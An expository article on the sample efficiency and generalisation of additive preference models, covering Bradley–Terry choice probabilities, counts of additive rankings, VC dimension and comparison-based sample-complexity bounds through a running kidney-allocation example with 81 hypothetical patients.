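# Sample efficiency and generalisation of additive preference models

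## What an additive preference model assumes

An additive preference model is a statistical model of what a person prefers, in which the value of each option is the sum of separate contributions from its features. For example, a flat's rent, size and distance from work each add or subtract their own amount, and the amount for a given rent is the same whether the flat is large or small. Some authors call such a model decomposable. Gérard Debreu in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, independently worked out when a sum of this kind can reproduce an ordering of options. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) call the additive model the most widely used and studied preference model in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*.

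The data usually come from comparison queries, which show a person two options and ask, "Do you prefer object A or object B?" (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021, *Preference learning along multiple criteria*). Most people find that easier than giving each option a calibrated score. Researchers have applied these queries to problems such as who should receive a donated kidney, how to share food among food banks, and how a language model should reply to a prompt (Flanigan and Si, 2026, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*).

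### The running example: 81 patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The first of their two studies described each patient by four features: number of child dependents, decades of life the transplant would add, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of past serious crimes. Each feature had three levels, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible patients and 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 different pairs.

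A session consisted of 60 queries, most of them random pairs, and participants could sit up to ten sessions over two weeks. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reanalysed the answers. After cleaning the data they had about 383 answers from each of 15 participants, which covers at most 12% of the pairs. A model has to fill in the rest. (They give the levels of life gained as one, two and three decades, where the original study has zero, one and two. An additive model attaches a number to each level whatever its label, so the discrepancy does no harm here.)

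### From utilities to choices

A preference model assigns each option x a number u(x), called its utility, which is higher for more preferred options. Engineers call this number a reward when they use it to train an AI system.

People do not answer with perfect consistency, though. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated controversial pairs across sessions, participants changed their answers roughly 10 to 18% of the time. Models therefore predict a probability of choice:

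P(x over y) = σ(u(x) − u(y))

Here σ is the link function, an increasing S-shaped function that turns a difference in utility into a probability. Statisticians often use "link" for the inverse of this function. It satisfies σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, so the probabilities of the two answers sum to one, and equal utilities give each answer probability σ(0) = 1/2. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), gives the Bradley–Terry model, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes as the predominant approach. The cumulative Gaussian function gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats both as models in which random noise is added to each option's utility at the moment of choice and the person picks whichever option comes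 out higher. The distribution of the noise determines the shape of σ.

Fitting the model means finding utilities that make the recorded answers probable. In the Bradley–Terry case, the learner minimises the sum of −log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)) over all answers. Language-model developers use the same formula. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), for example, the reward model scores a prompt together with a response, and is trained to score the preferred response above the other.

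This general model makes assumptions even without reference to features. Because it gives each patient a single number, it rules out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. It also can't represent concerns about the whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants an allocation rule to avoid disproportionately harming protected groups. For that person, the right answer about one pair depends on what happens in the others. Additivity is a further assumption.

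Only differences in utility enter the formula. Adding 100 to the utility of every patient changes no probability, so no number of comparisons can reveal the constant. A logistic link does fix the unit, because a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing the patient with the higher utility. Noisy answers therefore carry information about the size of a difference as well as its direction. If a person answered with no noise, their choices would reveal only an ordering, and the unit would be arbitrary too.

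### The additive form and its linear special case

An additive model restricts u to the form

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d) = Σ f_i(x_i)

where x_i is the level of feature i, d is the number of features, and each f_i depends on its own feature and nothing else. The functions themselves may have any shape. With three levels per feature, each one is just a list of three numbers. The values below are invented, to have something to calculate with:

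| Feature (levels) | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Decades of life gained (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Drinks per day (0, 2, 4) | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Past serious crimes (0, 1, 2) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Suppose patient A has one dependent, would gain one decade, did not drink and has no past crimes. Then u(A) = 1.0. Patient B has no dependents, would gain three decades, had two drinks a day and has no past crimes, so u(B) = 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The difference is 0.3, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 57% chance of being chosen. If both patients had two past crimes, both utilities would fall by 0.6, so the difference and the probability would stay the same. In an additive model, features on which two options agree never affect the comparison.

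Constants cancel within each feature as well. Adding 5 to all three numbers in the dependents row raises every patient's score by 5 and changes no choice, so every row in the table can start at zero without losing any information.

The linear preference model is the special case f_i(x_i) = w_i x_i, with one weight per feature, so equal steps in a feature must have equal effects. The drinks and crimes rows of the table satisfy this, but the dependents row does not, because the first dependent adds 1.0 and the second only 0.2. People often value features nonlinearly. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites an interview study on kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear transformations. A preference with a threshold on a single feature, such as whether a patient has any dependents, is not linear, but it is still additive. Much of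 the applied literature assumes the linear form. For instance, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal reward for a language model as approximately a weighted sum of scores on separate dimensions.

An additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of changing one feature depends on the level of another. Cousins and colleagues found one participant for whom decades of life gained seemed to matter only when the patient had no dependents. A single list of three numbers for life gained cannot express this, because the participant would need one list for patients with dependents and another for those without.

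### A condition on choices that yields additivity

Cousins and colleagues start from properties of the choices themselves, rather than assuming a sum, and ask what form a model must then have. Their key condition is called noninteractive compositionality. It applies to any patient and any two changes to different features, such as adding one dependent and adding two drinks a day. For each change, there is some probability that a person would choose the original patient over the version with only that change. The condition is that these two probabilities are enough to compute, by one fixed rule, the probability that the person would choose the original over a version with both changes.

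With the invented numbers, the extra dependent is worth +1.0, so the person chooses the changed patient over the original 73% of the time. The drinks are worth −0.5, which gives 38%. We can combine the two changes by converting both probabilities back into utility differences, adding these to get +0.5, and converting the sum into a probability, 62%. The calculation doesn't use the patient's crimes or life expectancy.

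The theorem needs three more conditions. The order in which the two patients appear must not matter. The probability that x is preferred to z must be a fixed continuous function of the probabilities that x is preferred to y and that y is preferred to z. And for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there must be another patient to whom the first is preferred with exactly that probability. Together, the four conditions imply that there is a link function and that each option has a utility, which is a sum of one function per feature. Cousins and colleagues need additional assumptions to show that these functions are linear and that the link is logistic. They also state a weaker condition that allows a few chosen features to alter how the others contribute to utility.

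The last of the three extra conditions cannot hold for 81 patients, because each patient is compared with only 80 others, which gives at most 80 different probabilities. The theorem applies to an idealised, continuous range of patients, so additivity on the small grid must still be assumed or tested.

The phrase "one fixed rule" is also a little too permissive. Suppose each patient's strength is a sum of positive contributions from the features, and each patient wins in proportion to strength. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which e^u adds up across features but u does not. Two changes still combine by a fixed rule, since the odds for the doubly changed patient against the original are the sum of the two separate odds, minus one. But features that two patients share now affect the comparison. If two patients have contributions of 2 and 1 from dependents and share a contribution of 1 from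 everything else, the first wins with probability 3/5. If the shared contribution is 8, the probability is 10/19, or about 53%. The condition must therefore specify that the effects of the two changes add on the utility scale, which does yield the additive form.

### Which scale, and which features

The restriction to the utility scale matters because probabilities do not add. If two patients are identical, the chance of either choice is 50%. Giving one of them two dependents adds 1.2 to that patient's utility and raises the chance of choosing them to 77%. Giving the patient three decades of life gained instead of one also adds 1.2 and has the same effect. Adding both gains of 27 points to 50% would give 104%, which is impossible. The model instead gives σ(2.4), or 92%. The second advantage adds 15 points rather than 27 only because the link function is S-shaped. Someone who looked only at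 percentages might conclude that the second advantage counts for less once a patient has the first, and report an interaction that does not exist.

Whether someone's preferences are additive also depends on the features used, so a claim of additivity is incomplete without a list of them. Ge and colleagues write a linear utility as u(x) = w · φ(x), where φ is a fixed function that turns the raw description of an option into numbers and can combine features. For example, a sum can represent the preferences of the participant who cared about life gained only for patients without dependents if we add a fifth feature, "decades gained if there are no dependents, otherwise zero". With 81 yes-or-no features, one for each patient, every possible utility is linear, so the assumption of additivity rules nothing out. Such a model would also be useless, because an answer about one patient would carry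 no information about any other.

### What the assumption is supposed to buy

A learner picks its model from a set called the hypothesis class. For the 81 patients, the smallest natural class contains only the linear models, a larger one contains all additive models, and the largest allows any assignment of 81 utilities. When the person's true preferences lie outside the chosen class, the model is misspecified. The preferences of the participant with the interaction between dependents and life gained lie outside the additive class over the four original features, and more data will not change that. A misspecified model can still predict well. In the first kidney study, for example, linear models predicted about 90% of held-out answers.

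Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Ge and colleagues define it by two tolerances, an error ε and a failure probability δ. In the kidney example, with both at 5%, it is the number of answered pairs a learner needs so that, in at least 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, it picks the truly preferred patient in at least 95% of new pairs. Learning accurate weights, rather than making accurate predictions, is a different and sometimes much harder goal.

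An unseen combination is an option whose feature levels each occur in the training data, but never together. For example, the data might include patients with four drinks a day and patients with two crimes, but no patient with both. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) points out that basic Bradley–Terry models, which have one free utility per patient, cannot generalise to options that appear in no comparison. An additive model estimates the contributions of four drinks and two crimes from other patients and adds them.

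Advocates of additive models tend to conflate three benefits that have different justifications. One is that the hypothesis class is smaller, which follows from counting and holds whether or not anyone's preferences are additive.

The claim that a learner needs fewer comparisons is statistical. Kitch and Shah state that, in general, stronger assumptions about preferences reduce the data needed to learn them. How much they reduce it depends on the noise and on which pairs the person sees. Ge and colleagues prove that even linear utilities can require an extremely large number of comparisons to learn when the pairs come from a source of near ties.

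Predicting preferences for unseen combinations of features requires the strongest assumption about the world. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) reviews proofs that additive functions can generalise to new combinations of familiar feature values, but calls the assumption behind them restrictive. Additivity must hold even for the combinations missing from the data. Suppose a person counts four drinks a day against a patient only if the patient also has a criminal record, and the training pairs never include a patient with both. An additive model could then fit every answer in the data and still be wrong about such a patient.

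## How additivity shrinks the set of possible preferences

How much additivity shrinks the set of possible preferences depends on whether we count parameters or rankings. For the 81 patients, it cuts the number of free parameters by a factor of ten and the number of possible rankings by a factor with more than a hundred digits. The reduction in parameters is the better guide to how much additivity helps learning.

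### Free parameters

Without structure, a learner must estimate a separate utility for every option. With d features of k levels each, there are k^d options, and one utility can be set to zero, which leaves k^d − 1 numbers to estimate. An additive model has k numbers for each feature, and one number per feature can be set to zero, which leaves only d(k − 1) to estimate. In the patient example, additivity reduces the count from 80 to 8.

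The baseline patient has the lowest level of every feature and a utility of zero. Eight patients differ from the baseline in one feature, 24 in two (six pairs of features, with 2 × 2 ways to change each pair), 32 in three and 16 in all four. In an additive model, the utilities of the first eight determine all the rest. With the invented numbers from the previous section, one dependent is worth 1.0 and four drinks a day are worth −1.0, so a patient with both who otherwise matches the baseline must have a utility of 0. An unrestricted model allows any utility for that patient, and the difference between that utility and the sum is a two-way interaction term. The 80 numbers therefore consist of 8 single-feature terms, 24 two-way terms, 32 three-way terms and 16 four-way terms, and additivity sets all 72 interaction terms to zero.

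The gap widens quickly as features are added. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes it infeasible in most applications to specify a utility for each outcome. They tested their method on a product-configuration problem with 26 features. Even if each feature had only two values, an unrestricted model would need 67,108,863 numbers, while an additive model would need 26.

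Some models fall between additive and fully general ones. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four yes/no features in which a person dislikes having three particular features together. Including a term for every combination of up to three features takes 14 numbers, but the four single-feature terms plus one term for the disliked combination take only five.

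### Rankings

Many different parameter values lead to the same choices. Since noiseless answers reveal only a ranking, another way to measure the size of a class is to count the rankings it allows.

Three yes/no features make eight options, which have 8! = 40,320 strict rankings (rankings without ties). To count the additive ones, suppose first that all three features are desirable and that their weights are a < b < c. The eight utilities are then the sums of the weights of the features present, and most of their order is already settled:

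0 < a < b < {c, a + b} < a + c < b + c < a + b + c

Only the order of c and a + b is undetermined, so there are two possible rankings. The three features can be ordered from smallest to largest weight in 3! = 6 ways. Each feature can be desirable or undesirable, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations of signs. The total is 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 additive rankings, or one in 420 of all rankings.

Mathematicians have counted larger cases in the study of comparative probability, which ranks events by how likely they are without giving them numbers. An event is a set of outcomes, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those outcomes, just as an option's utility here is the sum of the weights of its features. *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* (Maclagan, 1999) reports the counts for up to seven outcomes. The OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists them as 1, 1, 2,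 14, 516, 124,187 and 214,580,603. These figures assume positive weights in a known order of size, so we multiply the figure for n features by n! and 2^n to count all additive rankings.

Additivity is easy to confuse with monotonicity, the assumption that more of a feature is always better (or always worse), all else equal. Brouwer and Christensen (2017), in *Counterexamples to conjectures about Subset Takeaway and counting linear extensions*, count the rankings in which adding a feature always improves an option, whether or not the ranking is additive. Combining the two sets of counts gives this table:

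| Yes/no features | All strict rankings | Monotone, directions known | Additive, any directions | Additive, directions known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40,320 | 48 | 96 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 1,680,384 | 5,376 | 336 |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10^35 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1,981,440 | 61,920 |

With three features, knowing the directions rules out more rankings than additivity does. From four features on, additivity rules out far more, even though the additive column doesn't assume known directions. Fine and Gill (1976), in *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations*, derived bounds under which the number of additive orderings grows like 3 raised to a constant times n². There are (2^n)! rankings in total, and the logarithm of that number grows roughly like n × 2^n rather than n².

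These counts do not apply directly to the patients, who have three levels per feature, but we can work out an upper limit on the number of additive rankings. Shared features drop out of an additive comparison, so the question of one dependent against none, for example, must get the same answer in all 27 pairs that differ only in that feature. Removing such repeats reduces the 3,240 pairs to 1,200 distinct questions. Each question divides the eight-dimensional space of parameter values in two, with a flat boundary through the origin, and each region between the boundaries corresponds to one ranking. (Maclagan proves the equivalent statement for yes/no features.) In eight dimensions, 1,200 such boundaries create at most about 1.4 × 10^18 regions, compared with 81!, or about 5.8 × 10^120, unrestricted rankings.

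The rule that shared features never matter looks like the whole content of additivity. In 1951 Bruno de Finetti asked whether it is, in the setting of comparative probability, and in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that it isn't. The rule is enough for up to four yes/no features, but not for five. Maclagan gives an ordering that obeys the rule and yet would require weights satisfying all of these inequalities:

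w₄ < w₁ + w₂
w₂ + w₃ < w₁ + w₄
w₁ + w₅ < w₂ + w₄
w₁ + w₂ + w₄ < w₃ + w₅

The left-hand sides add up to 2w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ + 2w₄ + w₅, and so do the right-hand sides. A number cannot be smaller than itself, so no such weights exist. Of the orderings that obey the rule, 30 out of 546 fail in this way with five features, and 62% do with seven. Additivity therefore also requires a person's trade-offs between features to be consistent across several comparisons, and we cannot check this from any single pair.

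### VC dimension

The ratio between the two counts of rankings exaggerates how much easier learning becomes. A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so the logarithm of the count matters more than the count. Identifying one of 81! rankings takes about 401 halvings, while identifying one of 1.4 × 10^18 takes about 60.

Learning theorists usually measure the size of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of pairs if, for every possible combination of answers to those pairs, it contains a model that gives those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs that the class shatters. On a shattered set, a learner cannot infer anything about the answers to some pairs from the answers to the others.

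For arbitrary rankings of N options, the VC dimension is N − 1. *Semantic Sort* (2013) gives the proof for rankings of word pairs. It treats each option as a point and each comparison as a line joining two points. Any N lines among N points contain a closed loop. If the answers run around the loop, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranking agrees with them. Any set of N comparisons therefore has some combination of answers that no ranking can produce. If we instead choose N − 1 lines that form no loop, every combination of answers agrees with some ranking. For instance, we could compare the baseline patient with each of the other 80 and place each one above or below the baseline as we please. The VC dimension for the 81 patients is therefore 80.

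The VC dimension of additive models is 8. It is at least 8 because the eight patients who differ from the baseline in one feature can each be better or worse than the baseline, independently of one another. For any pair of patients, the model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of their differences on the eight parameters. Given any nine pairs, the nine lists of differences can be multiplied by numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. No additive model can give answers whose signs all match those of the nonzero multipliers, because the weighted sums, multiplied by the same numbers, would then add up to something positive as well as to zero. The dimension therefore cannot be 9. The five-feature ordering above fails for the same reason. Linear models have one weight per feature, so the same argument gives them a VC dimension of 4.

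In one pair of patients, neither drinks and only one has a dependent. A second pair is identical except that both patients have four drinks a day. These pairs form no loop, so a ranking can place the patient with a dependent higher in the first pair and lower in the second. An additive model has to order both pairs the same way.

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, reach the same two numbers from a model without utilities. A conditional preference network is a set of rules that order the levels of each feature, such as "if the patient has no dependents, more life gained is better". The paper considers only pairs that differ in one feature. With four features of three levels each, the VC dimension is 3⁴ − 1 = 80 if the rules may depend on other features in any non-circular way, at least 20 if each feature's order may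 depend on one other feature, and 8 if it may depend on none. On these pairs, the tenfold reduction therefore requires only that no feature's order depends on another feature. This is a weaker assumption than additivity, because it settles the order of levels within each feature but leaves open how a person trades one feature against another.

VC dimension matters because it determines whether a class of preferences can be learned. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) states the theorem that a class is learnable from random pairs, whatever distribution they come from, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The theorem assumes answers without noise. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) shows that when people sometimes make mistakes, a finite VC dimension gives a uniform bound on how fast the estimated preference approaches the true one. With 81 options, every class has a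 finite VC dimension, so the remaining question is how large that dimension is. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

If a feature is continuous, however, additivity alone does not keep the VC dimension finite. Suppose drinks per day can be any number and the function for drinks can have any shape. A learner could compare a non-drinker with otherwise identical patients who have 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 drinks and so on, and any combination of answers would be possible. There is no limit to the number of such comparisons, so the VC dimension is infinite. For continuous features, additivity has to be combined with some restriction on the shape of each function.

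### Smooth functions of continuous features

Statisticians commonly assume that the functions are smooth. Let s measure the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded, and let n be the number of observations. Charles Stone proved in the 1980s that the best achievable mean squared error shrinks at these rates:

- n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for an unrestricted function of d features
- n^(−2s/(2s+1)) for an additive function, whatever the value of d

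The error for an additive function falls at the same rate as the error for a function of a single feature. With s = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as much data for a linear function and about 18 times as much for an additive one. For an unrestricted function, it takes 100 times as much with four features and about 3,200 times as much with ten. More features still make an additive function harder to learn, because there are more functions to estimate, but they multiply the error by a constant and don't change the rate.

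Stone proved these results for regression, where each observation is a noisy measurement of the function itself. A comparison gives only a noisy sign of the difference between two values. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, show that the unrestricted rate still holds for comparisons. In their model, a competitor's score is a fixed strength plus an unknown smooth function of d circumstances, such as a tennis player's age. After N comparisons among n competitors, the squared error in the unknown function is at most of order N^(−2s/(2s+d)) + n/N, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches Stone's limit, and the second is the error from estimating the n strengths. The result requires, among other things, that the circumstances vary from one comparison to the next.

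*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds a different quantity for neural-network reward models: the average reward lost by picking the response the model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. The bound shrinks faster when people clearly prefer the best response to the others, but the number of input dimensions remains in the exponent however clear those preferences are.

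Both theorems concern unrestricted functions. Whether the additive rate also carries over to comparisons is less settled. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that existing theory for nonparametric logistic regression does not apply directly to Bradley–Terry reward models, because a single reward function has to score both options. For additive utilities this looks like a small obstacle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing x over y are

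f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) − f₁(y₁) − … − f_d(y_d)

which is a sum of 2d functions of one variable each. Stone extended the additive rate to logistic regression in 1986. A learner could estimate the 2d functions separately, reverse the sign of those for y, and average the two estimates for each feature. If the order in which the options appear is random, averaging should not increase the error. So the additive rate probably does hold for Bradley–Terry comparisons, at least when the pairs are well spread over the range of the features.

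### What linearity and monotonicity add

Additivity lets the function for each feature take any shape. For example, the models of Cousins and colleagues learn a separate "editing rule" for each feature, which might ignore the feature, apply a threshold to it or take its logarithm. But this freedom means a finely measured feature needs many numbers. If a study recorded life gained in months over a range of 20 years, that feature alone would have 241 levels and need 240 numbers, three times as many as the unrestricted model of the 81 patients.

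A linear model needs only one number per feature, however many levels the feature has. For yes/no features, linearity adds no restriction beyond additivity, because a straight line can always be drawn through two points. The counts of additive rankings in the table above are therefore also counts of linear rankings.

Monotonicity works differently. For the patients, the classes compare as follows:

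| Class of models for the 81 patients | Free parameters | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 80 | 80 |
| Additive | 8 | 8 |
| Additive, directions known | 8 | 7 |
| Linear | 4 | 4 |
| Linear, directions known | 4 | 3 |

Knowing the directions removes no parameters and lowers the VC dimension by only one. Each of the eight parameters can be treated as a step, such as the step from no dependents to one. A learner that knows the directions knows each step's sign but not its size. Seven suitable pairs, each setting a step in one feature against a step in another, can still receive any combination of answers. With eight pairs, some combination would require a step with the wrong sign.

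Knowing each feature's direction does, however, greatly reduce the number of possible rankings. Three levels have six possible orders, so four features have 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of orders, and by symmetry only one in 1,296 additive rankings fits the known directions. The directions also settle 1,215 of the 3,240 pairs before anyone answers a question, because in those pairs one patient is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. This is true even without additivity. The other 2,025 pairs involve trade-offs between features, and monotonicity alone gives very little help with those. Even for additive models with continuous features, it leaves the VC dimension infinite when there are at least two features.

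A long list of features can undo the reduction altogether, even if the list is less contrived than the earlier example, which had a yes/no feature for every patient. Ailon (2010), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, ranks options by a linear score and notes that the list of features may be infinite, but that its effective dimension never exceeds the number of options. Suppose a hospital described 81 actual patients by 40 features with three levels each. An additive model would have 40 × 2 = 80 free parameters, and it could reproduce any ranking of those 81 people unless their descriptions happened to overlap in a special way.

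## How many comparisons are needed when the pairs are given

In passive learning, an outside process picks the pairs and the learner only sees the answers. Anyone who downloads the kidney data, or trains a reward model on an existing set of ranked replies, is learning passively. With 8 parameters instead of 80, such a learner needs roughly a tenth as many comparisons for the same accuracy, assuming that the additive model is correct and that the pairs vary enough in every feature. If the pairs barely vary in one feature, having fewer parameters does not help.

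### A comparison as a labelled point

A linear model prefers x to y when w · φ(x) > w · φ(y), or equivalently when w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) > 0. Each comparison therefore gives the learner one point, φ(x) − φ(y), labelled by which side of a flat boundary through the origin it lies on. The weights w set the direction of the boundary. Ge and colleagues use this fact to turn preference learning into an older problem, learning a halfspace (everything on one side of a plane) from labelled points.

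An additive model takes the same form if φ has one yes/no entry for each level above the lowest. For the patients, the eight entries are one dependent, two dependents, two decades, three decades, two drinks, four drinks, one crime and two crimes. Patient A from the first section had one dependent and would gain one decade. Patient B had no dependents, would gain three decades and had two drinks a day. Their comparison becomes the point

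φ(A) − φ(B) = (1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0)

With the invented numbers, the weighted sum is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so A is on the preferred side.

### Answers without noise

Suppose first that a person always picks the patient with the higher utility, and that the pairs come independently from one source. Let m be the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues show that a number of comparisons of order

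(m + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough to predict all but a share ε of new pairs from the same source, with probability at least 1 − δ. They take the result from a 1989 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. The original version multiplies m by a further log(1/ε), which later work removed for some learners.

For a finite set of options, a short argument gives actual numbers, without the unspecified constant in "of order". If a ranking gets more than a share ε of the pairs wrong, the chance that it agrees with n random answers is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). If the class contains R rankings, the chance that any such ranking agrees with all n answers is at most R × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives n = (ln R + ln(1/δ))/ε. After that many answers, a learner can pick any ranking in the class that fits them all and, with probability at least 1 − δ, it will get at most a share ε of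 the pairs wrong.

The table applies this formula with both tolerances at 5%, assuming no exact ties. The first two counts of rankings come from the previous section. For linear models in four dimensions, the equal steps leave only 272 distinct questions, which allow at most 6.6 million rankings.

| Class of models for the 81 patients | Rankings, at most | Comparisons that suffice | Guaranteed error after 383 answers |
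|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 5.8 × 10^120 | 5,600 | 73% |
| Additive | 1.4 × 10^18 | 900 | 12% |
| Linear | 6.6 × 10^6 | 370 | 5% |

The last column uses the average number of answers that Cousins and colleagues had from each participant. A guarantee of at most 73% error is worthless, since tossing a coin gives 50%. A learner may well do better than these guarantees, because they cover even the worst possible choice among the surviving rankings.

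### Answers with Bradley–Terry noise

Real participants changed 10 to 18% of their answers on controversial pairs, so the noiseless case is too optimistic. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study what happens when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood. Leaving out a small technical term, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate ŵ satisfies

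‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ))/n)

The subscript Σ means that the data determine how much each error counts. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, write out the square of this norm:

‖ŵ − w‖²_Σ = average over the n pairs of [(ŵ − w) · (φ(x) − φ(y))]²

This is the mean squared error in the predicted utility differences. If the true difference between A and B is 0.3 and the model predicts 0.5, that pair contributes 0.04 to the average. An error in a weight contributes nothing if none of the pairs tests that weight.

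To keep the bound fixed, n must grow in proportion to m + log(1/δ). Going from 80 parameters to 8 therefore cuts the required n to about a tenth, or to 13% if we include the log term with δ at 5%. Yao and colleagues cite matching lower bounds, under which no method can achieve a worst-case squared error below the order of m/n, so the larger requirement for 80 parameters is not just the result of a loose bound.

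Standard large-sample theory gives a rough estimate of how many answers are needed. If a person chooses the first patient with probability p, one answer provides p(1 − p) units of information about the utility difference. With the invented utilities, this averages about 0.19 over random pairs, so the mean squared error after n answers is roughly m/(0.19n). Typical utility differences are around 1.2. If the errors are approximately normal, the additive model needs about 1,100 answers to order 95% of pairs correctly, and the unrestricted model needs about 11,000. With 383 answers, the additive model orders about 92% of pairs correctly, and the unrestricted model at most 78%.

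An additive model needs fewer comparisons because it pools data from all patients who share a feature level. In 383 random pairs, each patient appears nine or ten times on average, while each level of each feature appears about 255 times.

### What the constants hide

The constant C in the bound depends on the range of the utilities. In the full version, Zhu and colleagues divide by γ²n rather than n, where γ is the least information that any answer could carry. If R is the largest utility difference the model allows, then

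γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R))

In the patient example, the best possible patient has a utility of 2.4 and the worst −1.6, so R is at least 4. The bound then requires 200 times as many comparisons as it would if all utilities were nearly equal. Doubling every utility would multiply that number by another 2,800.

When a person almost always picks the better patient, their answers reveal the order but not the size of the difference, because picking that patient 98% of the time looks much the same as 99.9% in a small sample. The bound reflects this real difficulty, but it treats every pair as if it were the most lopsided one. In the example, an average answer carries about ten times as much information as an answer about that pair. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves guarantees that avoid this dependence on the most lopsided pair, and concludes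 that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. However, those guarantees are for a learner that chooses its own pairs, whereas here the pairs are given.

Yao and colleagues give explicit constants for the related problem of a long feature list, like the 80-parameter one at the end of the previous section. Suppose only 8 of the 80 weights differ from zero, but we don't know which. The best achievable squared error is then of order 8 × ln(80/8)/n, or about 18/n, instead of 80/n, which is most of the reduction we would get from knowing the eight. The method that attains this rate fits every possible set of eight weights, about 29 billion in all. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and comes close to the same rate if the features are not too strongly correlated.

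Under the Bradley–Terry model, their guarantee for the exhaustive method has a constant of about 1,280, even when no utility difference exceeds 1. With 95% confidence, the squared error is at most about 27,000/n, where n is the number of comparisons. A model that calls every pair a tie already has a squared error of at most 1, so the bound is uninformative below about 27,000 comparisons. Such bounds are useful for comparing classes of models but are a poor guide to how large a study should be.

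### Ranking with and without features

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, bound the error in the weights themselves when the pairs are a uniform random sample of all pairs. For features scaled between 0 and 1, the error is at most of order

(e^R/λ) √(m log(m/δ)/n)

where λ measures how well the pairs cover the least-tested combination of weights. If R and λ stay constant, the number of comparisons grows like m log m, and the number of options N does not enter.

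Without features, the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of options, N. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, list several results in which learning one free score per option takes on the order of N log N random comparisons. The logarithm arises because a learner can't place a patient who has never appeared, and it takes about 200 random pairs before each of the 81 patients has appeared at least once. An additive model doesn't have to see every patient. Adding a fifth feature with three levels would raise N from 81 to 243 but m only from 8 to 10, so N log N would grow almost fourfold and m log m by about 40%.

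Kadıoğlu and colleagues also point out that many proofs overlook the dependence between pairs that share an option, which arises when the options are a random sample from a larger population. They allow for this dependence and show that, if the features are normally distributed, about mN log³N/ε² comparisons are enough to learn the direction of the weights to within ε. That is more than the N log N needed without features, but the resulting model also applies to options outside the sample. The problem does not arise for the 81 patients, because they are the whole population. The number of parameters does not always predict how much data a model needs. Kadıoğlu and colleagues mention a medical study that used comparisons among 80 images to train a neural network with 5.9 million parameters, which then separated the classes in a test set well.

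### Near ties

Even when the learned weights are accurate, a small error can reverse the order of two options with similar utilities. Bower and Balzano show that the number of comparisons needed to order the options grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest utility gap between any two options that the learner must order correctly. The same rule holds for a single pair. Using a majority vote to identify the better of two patients with 95% confidence takes 11 answers if their utilities differ by 1, and nearly 1,100 if they differ by 0.1.

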